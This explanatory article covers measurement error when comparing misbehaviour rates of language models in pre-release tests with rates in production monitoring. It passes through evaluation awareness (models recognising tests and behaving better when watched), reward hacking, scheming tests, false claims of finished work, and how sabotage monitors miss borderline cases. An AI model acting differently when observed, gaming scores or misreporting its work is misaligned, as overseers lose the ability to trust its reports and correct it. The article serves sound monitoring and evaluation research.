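# Differential measurement error between evaluation graders and production classifiers

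## What is compared, and how each side is scored

Differential measurement error occurs when measurements are wrong more often in one of two compared groups than in the other. In AI safety, the problem arises when developers of large language models compare how often a model does something undesirable, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done, in tests before release and in real use afterwards. Anthropic, for instance, reported both kinds of evidence for its model Claude Opus 5, from an automated behavioural audit and from monitoring the model's deployment inside the company. A difference between the two rates may mean that a model behaves differently under test, but it may also arise because developers usually score the two sides with different instruments, which make different mistakes.

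### Two populations of transcripts

Evaluation graders and production classifiers both score transcripts. A transcript is the record of one interaction, including the user's messages, the model's replies, any actions it took through software tools and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before answering. Evaluation transcripts come from tests that researchers wrote or selected, often to provoke failures. Production transcripts come from people using the released model, and failures in them are rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI, June 2026).

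The quantity of interest is the behaviour gap, which is the true rate of a behaviour in production minus its true rate in evaluation. Tests concentrate on hard cases, so the choice of prompts alone should make the gap negative. A positive gap is more worrying because it would mean that the model misbehaves more in use than it did in the tests. One explanation is that the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can also lower the gap. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

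Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, recognises tests. They showed a separate instance of the model one complete transcript at a time and asked whether it came from production traffic or an evaluation. The instance classed 98.9 to 100% of transcripts as tests in each of six groups of traditional evaluations, which ranged from scheming scenarios to competition mathematics and coding. It also classed 5.38% of roughly 300,000 production conversations as tests. Its written reasoning relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. From an informal reading, the team judged that its mistakes on production traffic mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

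Those figures describe what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked. They do not show that it noticed unprompted or acted differently. Williams and colleagues searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and found them in 26.8% of scheming evaluations, 1.2% of reward-hacking evaluations (tests of whether a model games its scoring) and 0.018% of production conversations. The absence of such statements does not prove that a model is unaware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

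Models do not always recognize tests almost perfectly, either. Li and colleagues tried 12 models on 746 transcripts with more varied deployment data and obtained AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

The evidence that recognising a test changes models' behaviour is less direct. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate spontaneous statements of awareness with more refusals and inflated safety scores. The association could arise simply because the most obvious tests also contain the most obviously harmful requests. The paper also cites experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representations of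 being evaluated, which changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. These experiments are better evidence of a causal link, but they don't show how large the effect is in an ordinary test. One way to find out is to compare tests with production on similar tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a test can still represent deployment reasonably well if its task would arouse the same suspicion in deployment.

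### The evaluation grader

An evaluation grader is a person or a language model that scores transcripts against a written rubric. When a model does the grading, the developer first writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and defines a scale. The grader receives the rubric and the transcript, which sometimes includes the tested model's private reasoning, and writes a score, often with a short rationale. The developer then chooses a cut-off and counts the transcripts that reach it.

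In Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, the grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a score of 7 or more counts as present. Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.1 as the grader and ran three suites of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour. Even an expensive grader is affordable for a few hundred transcripts at a time.

The reported rate depends heavily on the severity cut-off. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model and had a monitor rate each result's severity from 0 to 4. Their main comparison counted results rated 3 or higher, which made up 34 tasks, or 0.063%. Another 13.62% were rated 1 or 2. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 1 would have multiplied the reported rate by more than 200, with the same grader and the same transcripts.

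The cost of a model grader depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost per transcript by multiplying the tokens (word fragments) read and written by their respective prices, adding the two results, and multiplying the sum by the number of scores averaged. Prices vary about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. The cost also depends on how often the grader reads the conversation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 500 tokens each, reading it once at the end means reading 10,000 tokens. Re-reading everything so far after each new message means reading 105,000, and this total grows with the square of the conversation's length.

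### The production classifier

A production classifier is an automated system that flags behaviour in real traffic using little compute. One common design is the activation probe, a small model that takes as input numbers the large model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

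As Gemini processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The probe uses the activations from one middle layer. In the design that the team selected for further study, it computes a value for each token, takes weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens, and outputs the highest average as a single score, with no rationale. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. The probe takes only the user's prompt as input, so it scores the request, whereas a rubric grader would usually score the model's response.

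Kramár and colleagues set the threshold mainly to avoid false alarms. They chose the value that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a validation set, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They did this because nearly all traffic is harmless, which means even a small false alarm rate inconveniences many legitimate users. A developer who wants to estimate how common a behaviour is might well choose a different threshold.

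The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier and is not much less accurate overall. Its weighted test error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. The probe missed fewer of the attacks buried in very long prompts (3%, against 6% for Flash) but more of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories (42%, against 21%).

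Cost is the main reason developers do not run the careful grader on everything. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Delay also matters because a system that blocks harmful replies has to decide while the user waits. Grading only a small random sample avoids both problems but finds few rare events. At a rate of 4 per 100,000 replies, a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none.

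Many systems therefore work in tiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends that probes filter in bulk and language models judge what remains. OpenAI's misuse safeguards also have two tiers. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a specially trained reasoning model then examines them. The second tier cannot catch what the first misses, so a transcript counts as flagged only if both tiers flag it.

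In practice, evaluation graders and production classifiers overlap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that with GPT-6 Astra the company extended misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference in its external deployment, at "significant compute cost". The monitor reviews the model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation, much as an evaluation grader would. Some practitioners reverse the usual arrangement. *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends preferring simple automatic checks for small, frequently repeated test sets and running the more expensive model judges on sampled live traffic. Williams and colleagues avoided the mismatch for their misbehaviour counts by applying the same GPT-5 Thinking graders to simulated and real conversations. The term "production classifier" therefore indicates only where an instrument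 runs, and readers of a comparison still have to find out what input the instrument receives and what threshold it uses.

### Counting the errors

We measure an instrument's mistakes against the reference grade, the most careful available judgement of a transcript. The table below shows an invented example in which a classifier scored 1,000 transcripts and reviewers gave each one a reference grade.

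| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true rate is the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour according to the reference grade, which is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The observed rate is the share that the instrument flags, which is 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. The observed rate is higher because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses.

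Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the instrument flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged, 855 of 900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.75. It is 1 for a perfect instrument and 0 for one that flags transcripts equally often whether or not they contain the behaviour.

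Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour, which here is 80 of 125, or 64%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the behaviour is. If only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contained the behaviour, an instrument with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Precision would fall to 25%, and the observed rate would be 6.5% against a true rate of 2%.

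The GPT-5.2 test detector can be scored the same way. It had a sensitivity of 98.9 to 100%, a false positive rate of 5.38% and a J of about 0.94. Its errors were unusually easy to count because the researchers knew which transcripts came from tests. There is no similar record of which transcripts contain misbehaviour, so someone has to grade them to find out.

Misclassification is equal when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, and differential when either one differs. For example, the selected Gemini probe had a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a historical breach. If production consisted of 1,000 ordinary coding prompts and an evaluation consisted of 1,000 look-alikes, with no real attacks in either, equal misclassification might mean 7 false flags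 on each side, so both observed rates would be too high by the same amount. At its actual error rates, the probe would flag about 7 prompts in production and 67 in the evaluation, an apparent difference of almost tenfold even though both true rates are zero. This difference arises even with the same probe and threshold on both sides. Scoring the evaluation with a rubric grader instead would add a second set of error rates, with no particular reason to match the probe's.

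## How unequal error rates create, hide or reverse a gap

An instrument flags a transcript for one of two reasons. Either the transcript contains the behaviour and the instrument catches it, or the transcript does not contain it and the instrument raises a false alarm. Adding the two shares together gives the observed rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

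In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12.5%. The same formula is easier to use in a rearranged form:

observed rate = false positive rate + J × true rate

If the behaviour never occurs, the observed rate equals the false positive rate. Each percentage-point increase in the true rate raises the observed rate by J percentage points. With a perfect instrument, the observed rate equals the true rate.

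For any other instrument, misses and false alarms cancel out at one true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this rate for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate (one minus sensitivity). The instrument overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so it overstates any true accuracy below 75%.

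Suppose a developer uses two instruments. The evaluation grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, and so a J of 0.94. The production classifier has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.999, and so a J of 0.599. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a classifier whose threshold was set mainly to avoid false alarms. False positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of 16.7% for the grader and 0.25% for the classifier. Between those two rates, the grader overestimates how often the behaviour occurs and the classifier underestimates it.

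### The three parts of an observed gap

Subtracting the evaluation's observed rate from production's gives the observed gap, which splits exactly into three parts:

observed gap = (mean J × behaviour gap) + (mean true rate × difference in J) + (difference in false positive rates)

Each mean is the simple average of the evaluation and production values, and each difference is production minus evaluation. The split comes from writing both observed rates in the rearranged form and subtracting the evaluation rate from the production rate. The difference in false positive rates is one term of the result. The rest is production's J times its true rate, minus the evaluation's J times its true rate. This splits into two terms because a difference between two products equals the mean of the first factor times the difference in the second, plus the mean of the second times the difference in the first.

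The instruments' errors shrink the real behaviour gap to mean J times its true size. The two instruments here have a mean J of 0.77, so about three quarters of a real difference appears in the measured gap.

The mean true rate times the difference in J arises because the better instrument detects more of the behaviour that both populations contain. This term is zero when the behaviour never occurs and grows as the behaviour becomes more common. Unequal diagnosis causes the same problem in epidemiology. *Information bias*, a handbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives the example of women who work night shifts and may attend breast cancer screening less often. Doctors would then miss more of their cancers, and a study could find too few cases among them even if their true rate were the same as other women's.

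The difference in false positive rates is the gap that would appear if neither population contained the behaviour. Unlike the other two parts, it stays the same size however rare the behaviour is. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, examined realistic error rates from medical screening and found that false positive rates, particularly the difference between them, caused most of the bias in comparisons of two groups.

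The use of means is a convention. Multiplying the behaviour gap by the production classifier's J, and the difference in J by the evaluation's true rate, would give the same total. This would change the sizes of those two parts but not the difference in false positive rates.

### One pair of instruments, three results

The table applies the two instruments to three pairs of true rates. All the gaps are in percentage points.

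| | False gap | Reversed gap | Hidden gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True rate, evaluation | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| True rate, production | 2% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Observed rate, evaluation | 2.88% | 1.94% | 1.47% |
| Observed rate, production | 1.30% | 1.30% | 1.48% |
| Behaviour gap | 0 | +1.00 | +1.80 |
| Mean J × behaviour gap | 0 | +0.77 | +1.39 |
| Mean true rate × difference in J | −0.68 | −0.51 | −0.48 |
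| Difference in false positive rates | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Observed gap | −1.58 | −0.64 | +0.01 |

When the true rate of the behaviour is 2% in both evaluation and production, the measured rate is more than twice as high in evaluation. More than half of this false gap comes from the grader's extra false alarms, and the rest comes from the classifier's extra misses.

When the true misbehavior rate is 1% in evaluation and 2% in production, the observed rate is about 0.64 points lower in production than in evaluation. The true difference adds about 0.77 points to the observed difference (production minus evaluation), but the unequal errors of the grader and the classifier subtract 1.41.

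With true rates of 0.5% and 2.3%, the errors almost exactly cancel a more than fourfold increase, giving observed rates of 1.47% and 1.48%. A reader who saw only the observed rates would probably conclude that the tests had predicted production very well. Similar observed rates are therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour unless the error rates are known.

The formula also shows that these instruments can hide a real increase. If the true rate is 1% in the evaluation, it has to exceed 3.07% in production before the classifier flags a larger share of transcripts than the grader does. Even if the behaviour never occurred in the evaluation, it would have to appear in 1.50% of production transcripts before the two observed rates matched.

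Unequal errors can also exaggerate a real difference. With a true rate of 2% in evaluation and 1% in production, the observed rates are 2.88% and 0.70%, so a true gap of −1 point appears as −2.18 points. Developers expect a negative gap, so they may not find an exaggerated one odd. But the direction of the distortion depends on the instruments. If the classifier's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.999, it would flag 6.1% of production transcripts at a true rate of 2%. The developer would see an alarming increase over the grader's 2.88%, although the model had not changed.

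Such distortions also occur with real instruments, even when the same instrument scores both sides. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the language model Mistral Large to judge two other models' answers to mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts gave a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction. On biology questions, the same judge had an estimated J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Fiedler compared two models on the same questions. Comparing tests with production also changes the prompts and usually the instrument, so the error rates have more room to differ.

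### Equal errors and bias towards zero

The study of this problem began in epidemiology. In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), the statistician Irwin Bross examined how misclassification affects ordinary significance tests. One of his examples closely resembles a production classifier. A large mental health survey can rarely give every respondent a psychiatric diagnosis, so researchers construct a questionnaire scale on a subsample and use a cut-off score to classify everyone else. Bross showed that errors equally common in both groups make a real difference harder to detect but do not, on average, create a false one.

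The reason is visible in the split. With equal sensitivity and equal specificity, the difference in J and the difference in false positive rates are both zero, which leaves:

observed gap = J × behaviour gap

If the evaluation grader scored both populations with the same error rates, a behaviour gap of 1 point would appear as 0.94 points. With the production classifier, it would appear as 0.60 points. Epidemiologists call this shrinking of the gap "bias towards the null", the null being no difference.

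Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, attributed the formula to earlier work by Rubin and colleagues and found "some comfort" in the result. They concluded that the errors never make the expected difference larger than the real one, and that if each kind of error affects fewer than half of cases, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher observed rate. An investigator who did not know the size of the errors could then treat an observed difference as a conservative estimate. The drawback was a loss of statistical power, so a study might miss a real difference.

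Gullen and colleagues also allowed for errors in assigning people to groups. In their example, half the sample belongs to each group, and both the diagnosis and the group label are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. The observed difference falls to 64% of the true one, compared with 80% if only the diagnoses are wrong. Transcripts could be mislabelled in a similar way if developers' own tests end up in production logs. If 5% of the transcripts labelled as production were really tests of the same kind as the evaluation, the observed gap would shrink by a further 5%.

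This reassurance depends on the errors being equal. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists using different measurement methods for the two groups being compared as one cause of differential error. When the errors differ, the bias can go in either direction, as IARC's chapter also states for errors in diagnosis.

Even a small difference between error rates can mean that the bias is no longer certain to be towards the null. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples where this happens with approximately equal errors, and advises against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the situation.

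Suppose the evaluation grader scores both populations, and the true rates are 1% in evaluation and 2% in production. If its specificity is 99.0% in both, the observed gap is 0.94 points, slightly below the true gap of 1 point. If its specificity in production is 98.9% instead, the extra false positives add about 0.1 points, and the observed gap rises to 1.04 points. When a grader is accurate, equal error rates shrink the gap very little, so even a slight difference in error rates between the populations can turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

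Turning a score into a yes-or-no judgement can by itself make error rates unequal. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that a continuous measurement with equal errors in two groups can acquire unequal ones when researchers divide it into categories. The same can happen with a severity scale. Suppose a grader scores transcripts from 1 to 10, counts 7 or more as misbehaviour, and scores a tenth of transcripts one point too high in both the evaluation and production. Only transcripts that deserve a 6 can become false positives. If these make up 30% of the harmless transcripts in the evaluation and 1% of those in production, the false positive rates are 3% and 0.1%, even though scoring errors are equally common in both.

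Exactly equal error rates shrink the estimated difference on average over many repetitions, but a particular study can still overestimate it. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated this by simulating studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to a hazard that raised the risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%, a true risk ratio of 1.5. The record of exposure was wrong for 20% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people, regardless of disease. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average estimate was about 1.28, closer to the null than the true ratio. However, 19% of the studies overestimated the ratio, and 9% put it below 1, which would wrongly suggest that the hazard lowered the risk.

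Those deviations came from chance. When Jurek and colleagues raised the risk in the unexposed group to 10%, almost every estimate fell between 1 and 1.5, because each study contained many more cases. Production failure rates are closer to the 1% setting, and often much lower, so a single comparison can easily differ from the average.

More data reduces sampling error but not bias. van Smeden and colleagues call it a myth that a large sample compensates for measurement error. In the false-gap example, 1,000 transcripts on each side would give an observed gap of about −1.58 points, with a 95% margin of roughly ±1.25 points. With 100,000 on each side, the margin would be only ±0.13 points, and the developer would be far more confident in a gap that does not exist. Production logs are particularly dangerous in this way because they are so large that sampling error can look negligible.

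### Differences and ratios

A developer can compare the two rates by their difference or their ratio, and error affects each differently. In the three cases above, the true production rate is 1, 2 and 4.6 times the evaluation rate, but the observed ratios are 0.45, 0.67 and about 1.

With equal errors, J alone determines how much of a difference survives. A ratio depends heavily on the false positive rate as well, because false alarms add roughly the same amount to both observed rates and pull the ratio towards 1. The instrument that is better for one purpose may therefore be worse for the other. Take true rates of 1% and 2%, and let each instrument score both populations with unchanged error rates:

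| | Observed difference | Observed ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| True values | 1.00 points | 2.00 |
| Evaluation grader on both sides | 0.94 points | 1.48 |
| Production classifier on both sides | 0.60 points | 1.86 |

The grader preserves more of the difference because it misses so little. The classifier misses 40% of the behaviour in both populations, but equal losses cancel in the ratio, and it preserves more of the ratio because it has a tenth as many false alarms. With no false alarms and the same sensitivity in both populations, the observed ratio would equal the true ratio, however low the sensitivity was. If the sensitivities differed and there were still no false alarms, the observed ratio would be the true ratio multiplied by production's sensitivity and divided by the evaluation's. Sensitivities of 0.60 in production and 0.95 in the evaluation would reduce every ratio by 37%.

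Copeland and colleagues showed in 1977 how quickly false positives can shrink a risk ratio. Martin, in *Example of Misclassification Bias*, explains their graphs, which assume a true risk ratio of 2 and equal error rates in both groups. A small drop in specificity lowers the observed ratio a lot, while varying the sensitivity changes it comparatively little. In one of their scenarios, the true risks are 5% and 2.5% and sensitivity is 90%. If specificity falls from 100% to 95%, the observed risks become 9.25% and 7.13%, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.30. The ratio falls less for common diseases. With true risks of 20% and 10% and the same error rates, the observed ratio is 1.63.

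Ratios become especially unreliable when a behaviour is common in tests and rare in use. Suppose the true rates are 20% in evaluation and 10 per 100,000 in production. The grader flags 19.8% of evaluation transcripts, and the classifier flags 106 per 100,000 in production. The observed difference of 19.7 points is close to the true 20.0, but the observed ratio is 187 when the true ratio is 2,000. A developer could safely report that the tests provoke the behaviour far more often than ordinary use does, but not how many times more often.

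### Rare behaviours

Almost all of the classifier's 106 flags in that example are false. Of every 100,000 production transcripts, 10 contain the behaviour, and the classifier catches 6 of them. With a specificity of 99.9%, it also wrongly flags about 0.1% of the other 99,990, which is about 100 transcripts, or ten times the number that contain the behaviour.

The next table shows the flags per 100,000 transcripts, with the precision of each instrument, as the behaviour becomes rarer.

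| True cases per 100,000 | Grader flags | Grader precision | Classifier flags | Classifier precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 2,880 | 66% | 1,298 | 92% |
| 100 | 1,094 | 8.7% | 160 | 38% |
| 10 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 106 | 5.7% |

Only the true rate changes from row to row. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the same effect in medical tests, where precision is called positive predictive value. Precision measured on evaluation transcripts, where the behaviour is common, is therefore a poor guide to precision in production.

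Precision is also a poor guide to which instrument is more accurate overall, because it doesn't account for missed cases. At 2,000 cases per 100,000 transcripts, a reviewer who checked only the flagged transcripts would find that the classifier was right 92% of the time and the grader 66%. The classifier would seem better, although it misses 800 of the 2,000 cases and the grader misses 100.

As the true rate falls, the difference in false positive rates comes to account for almost all of the observed gap. If the behaviour occurs in 10 per 100,000 transcripts on both sides, the observed rates are 1,009 and 106 per 100,000. The difference in false positive rates accounts for 900 of the resulting false gap of 903. Goldberg's finding about screening tests is nearly a mathematical necessity when the behaviour is this rare.

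Real changes are therefore hard to see. If the true rate in production doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the classifier's flags would rise from 106 to 112. If the true rate stayed at 10 but the classifier's specificity slipped from 99.90% to 99.89%, flags would rise to 116, a larger increase than the doubling would cause. A change in the kind of harmless traffic that users send could easily reduce specificity by that much.

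For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 10 cases per 100,000, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.994%, assuming the same sensitivity. Some instruments reach that level. An instrument's false positive rate cannot exceed its overall flag rate, as long as it flags transcripts with the behaviour more often than those without it. Williams and colleagues found one kind of misbehaviour in about 2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. If that figure is a raw count of flags, their grader's false positive rate for that behaviour on that traffic was at most about 2 per 100,000.

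A low observed rate limits how many false alarms there can be, even before anyone has measured the error rates. The limit is much weaker for an evaluation with many flags. For example, an observed rate of 2% rules out only false positive rates above 2%, so without further checks every flag could be false.

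## Finding where the two measurements differ

Developers can find many causes of unequal error rates before anyone assigns reference grades. They can compare the two sets of grading instructions, save the exact text that each instrument receives, and read a few dozen flagged transcripts from each population. This audit should come before labelling because some faults, such as mismatched severity thresholds, are easy to fix outright, and because labels collected for the wrong definition are of little use. The first two of the audit's five parts establish what each side counts, and the other three look for reasons an instrument might count it less accurately on one side.

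Using the same instrument for both populations removes any difference between instruments, but it does not replace the audit. The instrument's error rates also depend on the transcripts, so they can still differ between the two populations.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, demonstrated this with four open-source safety judges, which are language models trained to label other models' responses as harmful or safe. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Fresh human labels for the rewritten responses matched the originals in 99 to 100% of cases, so the correct verdicts had hardly changed. The story versions caused the largest errors:

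| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Suppose that 10% of responses are harmful in both populations, but that evaluation responses resemble the originals and production responses read like stories. The HarmBench judge would flag 28.6% of evaluation responses and 19.0% of production responses, a gap of almost 10 points with no difference in behaviour. Each percentage in the table comes from only 50 responses, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Three of the four judges flagged fewer responses when they read like stories, but LLaMA Guard flagged more, so the direction of the gap also depends on the judge.

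### The definition and the severity threshold

The first check is to compare the grader's and the classifier's written definitions and list the cases that only one of them includes. Typical examples are partial compliance, fiction, quotation and failed attempts. If the definitions differ, the flags from one will cluster around a kind of request that the other does not flag.

A grader can also depart from the policy it is supposed to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a hate score of 0.868 on a set of difficult prompts, meaning that the grader found no violation in 86.8% of the model's responses. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.943. At face value, violations had more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies allow. This fault would create a gap between the two measurements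 if one population contained many translation requests and the other few. Sorting the flagged transcripts by what the user asked for is a quick way to find such cases.

The severity threshold needs a separate check, even when the grader and the classifier use the same number. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses to find misbehaviour by coding agents. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and the table shows its recall when only ratings of 3 or higher count as flags.

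| Test set | Recall at severity 3 or higher |
|---|---:|
| OAI-repo-sabotage (synthetic) | 100% |
| BashArena (synthetic) | 99.1% |
| 21 real internal transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% |

With the threshold lowered to 2, recall on the borderline transcripts rose to 98.2%. The monitor had detected something wrong in nearly all of them but often rated it one level too low to count. Its recall therefore depends on how many of the cases are borderline. If half of the cases in production were borderline and the rest resembled the 21 clear ones, recall at the original threshold would be about 83%. On an evaluation made up of blatant sabotage, the same monitor and threshold would have a recall of 99% or more. The figure for the clear real cases is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of only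 21 transcripts.

A simple test for this fault is to recalculate both observed rates with the threshold one level lower and one level higher. If the gap changes sign or most of it disappears, the result depends on how each instrument treats borderline cases, and labellers should concentrate on those.

Auditors should also check whether both prompts name the behaviour explicitly. OpenAI removed the description of one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's prompt and reran the monitor on production examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of severity 3 traffic at 2 or higher, but it rated less than half at 3. If one prompt describes a behaviour and the other covers it only with a general clause about "other misconduct", the behaviour could therefore seem much rarer in the second measurement. This matters especially for new kinds of misbehaviour, which neither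 prompt describes yet.

A grader and a classifier given the same definition may still apply different standards. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models classify prompts as safe or unsafe under different policies. One altered policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. They were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one.

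When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the models followed the altered policies more than twice as well. This suggests that they had kept applying a standard of safety learned in training, rather than simply misunderstanding the instructions. Two graders with the same rubric may therefore apply different standards. A developer can test for this by reversing one clause of the rubric and counting how many verdicts change. If very few do, the wording of the rubric is a poor guide to what the grader measures.

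### The unit scored

An observed rate may be calculated per reply, per conversation or per user. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the final reply in each conversation. The standard evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also score the final response, but its evaluations using simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm count violations in any response.

Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies can raise the measured rate of a behaviour. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of containing the behaviour, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing it at least once. Scoring final replies in production and whole conversations in the evaluation would then produce rates of 1% and 18% from identical behaviour.

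False alarms accumulate in the same way. An instrument with a false positive rate of 0.1% per reply would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless 20-reply conversations, and about 63% of users who each had 50 such conversations. In practice, errors tend to cluster in particular conversations, which lowers these totals, but the false positive rate per user will still be far higher than the rate per reply.

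A judge's false positives can change how attacks on a model's safeguards rank. Researchers often count an attack as successful if a judge flags any one of many responses, and an attack called Best-of-N may generate up to 10,000 responses to a single request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to estimate how many flagged responses were harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The labellers saw only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so these data provide little evidence of how much harmful content judges miss.

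The unit can also be smaller than a reply. OpenAI reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, individual factual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. Its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Both figures may be right, but comparing the first with a per-response rate from elsewhere would be a mistake.

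Written descriptions of the unit being scored are easy to misread. For its simulated conversations, OpenAI describes checking whether "any assistant response" violates policy, then defines the metric as the share of assistant messages that do not. If every conversation had ten assistant messages and half of the conversations contained exactly one violating message, 50% of conversations and 95% of messages would be free of violations. The scoring code, or the denominator if the developer publishes it, should show which unit was used.

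The auditor can usually see a mismatch by plotting the flag rate against the number of replies in a conversation. If the rate rises steadily with length in one measurement and stays flat in the other, the two probably use different units. The auditor can fix this by recalculating both rates for the same unit. A rate for final replies is often the easiest to reproduce, but it misses any behaviour that occurs earlier.

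### What the scorer can see

Two graders with the same prompt may still receive different evidence. One may be given the model's private reasoning, the results of its tool calls and the developer's hidden instructions, while the other is given only what the user saw. To check for this, the auditor saves the complete input to each grader for a small sample of transcripts and compares the inputs line by line. Software often shortens long inputs without recording it, so the saved inputs are more reliable than a description of what each grader receives.

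A grader cannot apply some definitions without seeing the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues count a reply as "fabricated facts" if it presents information as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not. A grader that sees only the reply can judge whether the information is false, but may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate invention. Similarly, a grader that cannot see tool results cannot tell whether a model that reports passing tests ran them.

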